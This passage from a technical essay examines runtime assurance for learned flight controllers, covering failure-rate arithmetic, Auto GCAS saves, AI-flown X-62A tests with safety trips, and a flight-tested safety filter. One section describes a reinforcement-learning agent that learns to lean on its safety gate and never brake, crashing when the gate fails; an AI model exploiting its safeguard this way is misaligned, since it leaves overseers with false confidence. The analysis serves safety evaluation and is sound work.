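The probability calculation favours AFRL's position. The proofs assume that the trusted parts always work, but real ones sometimes fail, and the number of failures depends on how often they have to intervene. If the protection fails once in a million demands and the network misbehaves once in 1,000 hours, the result is one catastrophe per billion hours, which meets the target. If the network misbehaves once in 10 hours in winter light, the same protection allows a catastrophe every 10 million hours. If it pushes against a limit 100 times an hour, there is a catastrophe every 10,000 hours.

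In practice, the argument needs an upper limit on how often the network misbehaves. Without one, an applicant would have to assume that the network makes a dangerous demand in every control cycle. At ten cycles a second, the protection would then have to fail no more than about once in 36 trillion demands, a rate no test could demonstrate.

Showing that the network meets that limit takes far less evidence than certifying the network would. About 3,000 hours without a dangerous command would support a rate of one in 1,000 hours with 95 percent confidence, whereas testing the network alone would take three billion hours. Testers can collect the 3,000 hours with the gate in place, counting each justified intervention as misbehaviour by the network. The hours must cover the conditions in which the network will operate, and testers must collect them again after retraining.

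## What tests and flights have shown

Engineers can calculate how reliable a gate needs to be, but only tests and service can show whether it meets that requirement. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service since September 2014, but it guards against the mistakes of human pilots rather than those of learned controllers. Learned controllers have flown a modified F-16 since December 2022, with a safety pilot on board.

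### Twelve years of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's current position and projected path, waits until the last instant at which it can still avoid a collision, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

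The last instant for starting a recovery depends heavily on the dive. Suppose an F-16 dives at 900 feet per second, takes one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 g. From a 45-degree dive it loses about 2,400 feet before it is level, and from a 60-degree dive about 3,700 feet. A fixed trigger height would be too late in some dives and needlessly early in others. A terrain database that puts the ground 100 feet too low would also delay the trigger, by about a sixth of a second in the 45-degree dive.

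Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which Auto GCAS saved a student pilot. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A cockpit warning sounded at about 11,000 feet, and the instructor, watching from his own aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of that descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

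Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours with the system before it entered service and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries. That is about one every five minutes, far more often than the system is needed in real flight. Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the system, lists 12 saves on its *Auto GCAS* page, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Castrejon gives the same totals in an Air Force article, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* called them minimum figures.

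To work out a success rate, an engineer would need to know the number of saves, the number of collisions the system failed to prevent, the number of nuisance activations and the hours flown. In August 2016, when the system had saved four pilots, a test squadron was still testing fixes to issues found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Counting a save also takes judgement. An unconscious pilot clearly needed help, but other cases are harder to classify. In the first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Investigators of such a case have to decide whether the pilot would have pulled up in time. If they decide that he would have, the activation counts as a nuisance.

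The case for Auto GCAS is still strong. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of those deaths, which would be almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

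The record only partly supports runtime assurance for learned controllers. The terrain check and the pull-up work the same way whether a pilot or a network is flying. But conscious pilots try to stay away from the ground, so the system rarely has to act. A network that has learned to fly as low as the gate allows might trigger it on every flight. Each activation is another chance for the protection to fail, and 12 saves in 12 years are no evidence that it would be reliable if it had to act that often.

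### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight control. Between 1 and 16 December 2022, learned agents flew it in 12 tests, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. AFRL's agents fought simulated opponents at long range, and agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme did so at close range.

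A system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, protects the aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The limits lie well inside what the aircraft can do, because engineers, as Castrejon explains, shrink the real flight envelope to a "sandbox".

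This is a Simplex design with a latched gate, and its recovery function relies partly on a person on board. The flights are therefore good evidence that an unverified network can fly a fighter safely under these conditions, but little evidence that it could do so with nobody on board.

Slides published by MIT (2024) describe the protection on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft whose learned agents command load factor (the g the aircraft pulls), roll rate and throttle. One mechanism clips each command to a permitted range, and an external monitor disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds a speed or altitude limit. Engineers also trained the agents to stay within the limits, and the agent disables itself as a backup to the monitor. The backup helps if the monitor fails, but engineers can't rely on it if the fault is in the agent's own software.

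#### From simulated opponents to live sensors

In September 2023, AI agents trained in billions of simulations flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the team added them before the live flights. Without those rules, an agent could have won simulated fights with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft.

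Until recently the agents also received easier data than an operational aircraft would. As late as May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed real sensors and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A tests lacked. The HAVE HEAT tests added a real sensor in April 2026. An agent used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. A safety pilot was on board. The Air Force disclosed the tests on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

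Live sensor data adds a risk that the safety trips may not cover. Limits on speed, altitude and load can stop an agent from overstressing the aircraft, but they don't detect when the agent has misjudged the distance to its target. A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed a third-party agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits the operator sets. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not describe how the rules work.

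#### How often the limits acted

Officials have said more about the safety pilots than about the automatic limits. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the 21 missions before the dogfights. According to a U.S. Air Force release, during the dogfights the test pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI.

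Neither statement gives the number of safety trips. A trip disengages the agent automatically, so the pilot doesn't need to use the switch. The switch could therefore have gone unused whether there were no trips or several. Hefron may have meant to include trips, but the Air Force's accounts of the December 2022 and April 2026 tests don't give a number either.

The agents also changed between flights. An AFRL official quoted in the Air Force's account of the December 2022 tests credited the safety trips with allowing the team to update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. This is a benefit of runtime assurance, because the safety case did not depend on the agent. But it also means that the 21 missions provide less evidence about any one network than 21 missions with the same network would.

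### A filter under attack from a test pilot

The X-62A has also provided a direct test of a safety filter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the current state, usually a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along that path, h, determines how much control the fallback gets:

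u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_fallback, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. When h is zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, the fallback commands 1.5 g and λ is 0.7. The aircraft then receives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.2 g. The constant β sets how late and how sharply the fallback takes over.

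The calculation doesn't need an optimiser or the derivatives that make implicit filters computationally demanding. The safety proof is simple because the command on the boundary of the safe set is the fallback's, which keeps the aircraft in the set. However, the proof applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and omits wind.

The filter acted on motion commands, setting the load factor and roll rate. Existing software below it converted these into control-surface movements, so the design depended on that software to carry out the commands.

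#### Where the limits held and where they slipped

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. It bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit, because λ kept changing and control moved back and forth between the pilot and the fallback. A sharper blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control, and the researchers chose to preserve the pilot's control. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor.

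In the first geofence test, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the fence and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards it. Later tests combined the fence with an altitude floor and a load limit. Hobbs described this combination to Castrejon as one of the field's biggest challenges. In one of these tests, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees with a load limit of 4 g. A level turn at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, which leaves very little lift for climbing away from the floor. Limits that are easy to satisfy separately can leave almost no safe commands when they apply together.

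Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. They enforced the load limits by clamping the command, because in their model the aircraft never overshoots a commanded load, but the real aircraft did. A slightly tighter clamp would probably have prevented this, and the excess was far smaller than what the pilot had asked for. But under the ASTM standard, a runtime assurance system fails when the aircraft leaves its predefined bounds. If 4 g was such a bound, some of the 14 test points were failures.

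The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter did not control airspeed, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Without a safety pilot, an aircraft could stay within every monitored limit and still stall.

A test pilot is in some ways a harder test than a network, because he knows where the limits are and deliberately tries to exceed them. He makes the filter intervene more often in an hour than a good network might in a year. But a person moves a stick smoothly, whereas a faulty network might alternate between full left and full right in successive cycles. The Guardrails flights did not test the filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter with such a network, but in a simulation of the X-62A.

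### Training an agent with the filter in place

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Engineers can train it without a filter and penalise violations, or they can put a filter between the agent and the simulated machine. Researchers call a filter used this way a shield, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A shield prevents violations during training, which is essential if the agent learns on a real machine, but the agent can also learn to rely on the shield.

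The spacecraft from the earlier examples shows how. It starts at rest 1.75 units from an object, can accelerate or brake at 1, and must not pass the object. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for arriving quickly, and a Simplex gate brakes whenever braking becomes necessary. The agent's best strategy is then to command full acceleration all the time. The spacecraft accelerates for 1.3 seconds, the gate brakes for another 1.3, and the spacecraft stops at the object. With the gate working, the spacecraft never passes the object, but the agent never learns to brake. If the gate fails, the spacecraft hits the object at a speed of about 1.9.

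Such an agent needs the gate on every approach, while an agent trained to brake on its own would need it only when something went wrong.

Engineers can discourage this reliance by deducting reward whenever the filter changes a command. If the deduction is small, the agent may still take the faster approach, but one that is too large may teach it to stay so far from the object that it never docks.

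Engineers can test whether an agent relies on its filter by training one version without the filter, another with it, and a third with it and a reward deduction for each intervention. They then run each version in simulation from the same starting states, with the filter on and with it off. The spacecraft agent would have no violations with the filter on and would crash in every run with it off. Each version needs several training runs because agents trained the same way can turn out differently.

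AFRL's docking comparison and the inspection simulation by Ravaioli and colleagues show only whether a gate can contain the commands it was tested on. Only runs with the gate switched off can show whether an agent learned to behave well while the gate was on.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A run of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The table gives that limit at 95 percent confidence for several of the tests, on the assumption that none of the trials failed:

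| Evidence | Trials | Upper limit on failures per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs of the wheeled robot | 4,000 | 0.07% |
| Auto GCAS recoveries before service | about 1,600 | 0.19% |
| AI-flown intercepts | 27 | 11% |
| Test points with the X-62A filter | 14 | 19% |
| Auto GCAS saves in service | 12 | 22% |

The assumption is generous, because the X-62A filter did not always hold the load limit and a count of saves omits any crash that Auto GCAS failed to prevent. Even so, every figure is far above the one failure in a million demands from the reliability example.

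The best figure in the table, 0.07 percent, applies only to the simulation. With the same monitor settings, the real robot broke the limit that its simulated version had kept in every run. Simulation is still the best way to collect millions of demands, including ones too dangerous to create with a real machine, but engineers first have to show that the simulator reproduces the delays and motion they measure on the hardware.

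Staged tests supply those measurements. The overshoot in load factor on the X-62A appeared because the real aircraft responded differently from its model. A related filter on a small quadrotor, also described by Singletary and colleagues, brought the drone to a stop from over 100 kilometres per hour before it reached a virtual wall. Researchers can risk more failures with small robots than with fighters, so they could simulate an attack on the hypervisor-equipped rover's network. But engineers chose the dangers in all these tests, so a gate that does well in them may still miss a danger the engineers did not anticipate.

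Only operational use exposes a monitor to situations that nobody planned. Auto GCAS has had to respond to unconscious pilots and to a strafing run that continued too long, in whatever weather and terrain the flights involved. Operational use is therefore the best source of evidence on common-cause failures, but that evidence accumulates slowly, and engineers learn about near misses only if the aircraft records them.

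### When nothing happens

Few interventions in a test may mean that the controller is good or that the monitor fails to detect danger. SOTER's simulated drone, for example, rarely used its safe controllers but crashed repeatedly.

Hours in which the monitor stays silent can even lower confidence that it works. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that the monitor works and expect the network to cause one demand every 10 hours on average. A working monitor would have about a 37 percent chance of staying silent for 10 hours, whereas a failed one would certainly stay silent. After 10 silent hours, the engineers should be only 77 percent sure that the monitor works, and after 30 silent hours only 31 percent. If they were less certain about the network to begin with, they could also reasonably attribute the silence to the network causing fewer demands than expected.

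When a monitor never intervenes during a flight, engineers can use a second record of the flight, such as a ground radar track that the monitor never received, to tell whether the monitor failed or was never tested. If the record shows that the aircraft never came within 2,000 feet of the floor, the flight did not test the floor monitor. If it shows that the aircraft crossed the trigger line and the gate did nothing, the monitor failed. Engineers can also inject dangerous commands during the same campaign to check whether the monitor was working on those days.

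### What a test report has to contain

The following measurements would let an assessor interpret a result, whether it comes from a simulator, a test range or service:

| Measurement | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Hours and conditions for each version of the network and the gate | Results for one version may not apply to the next |
| Closest approach to each limit, and time spent near it | Zero violations mean little if the machine stayed far away |
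| Number of real demands, from an independent record | Missed dangers do not appear in the gate's own log |
| Activations of each clamp, filter and trip, and takeovers by people | A pilot's unused switch gives no count of automatic trips |
| Nuisance activations, with the criterion used | The same pull-up can count as a save or a nuisance |
| Largest excess over each limit, and how long it lasted | A success rate can hide small violations |
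| Time from the demand to the change in motion | The switching rule depends on this delay |
| Important quantities that no monitor limits | The X-62A lost speed while its filter enforced other limits |
| Task success with the gate on, and in simulation with it off | The difference reveals interference and reliance on the gate |

Testers should write down the trigger line, the safety bound and the definition of failure before the first run. On the X-62A, for example, an overshoot to 4.2 g would be a success with a margin of 0.3 g if the 4 g load limit was a trigger line inside a safety bound of 4.5 g, but a failure if 4 g was the safety bound itself. If testers could choose between these after the flight, they could call almost any small violation a success.
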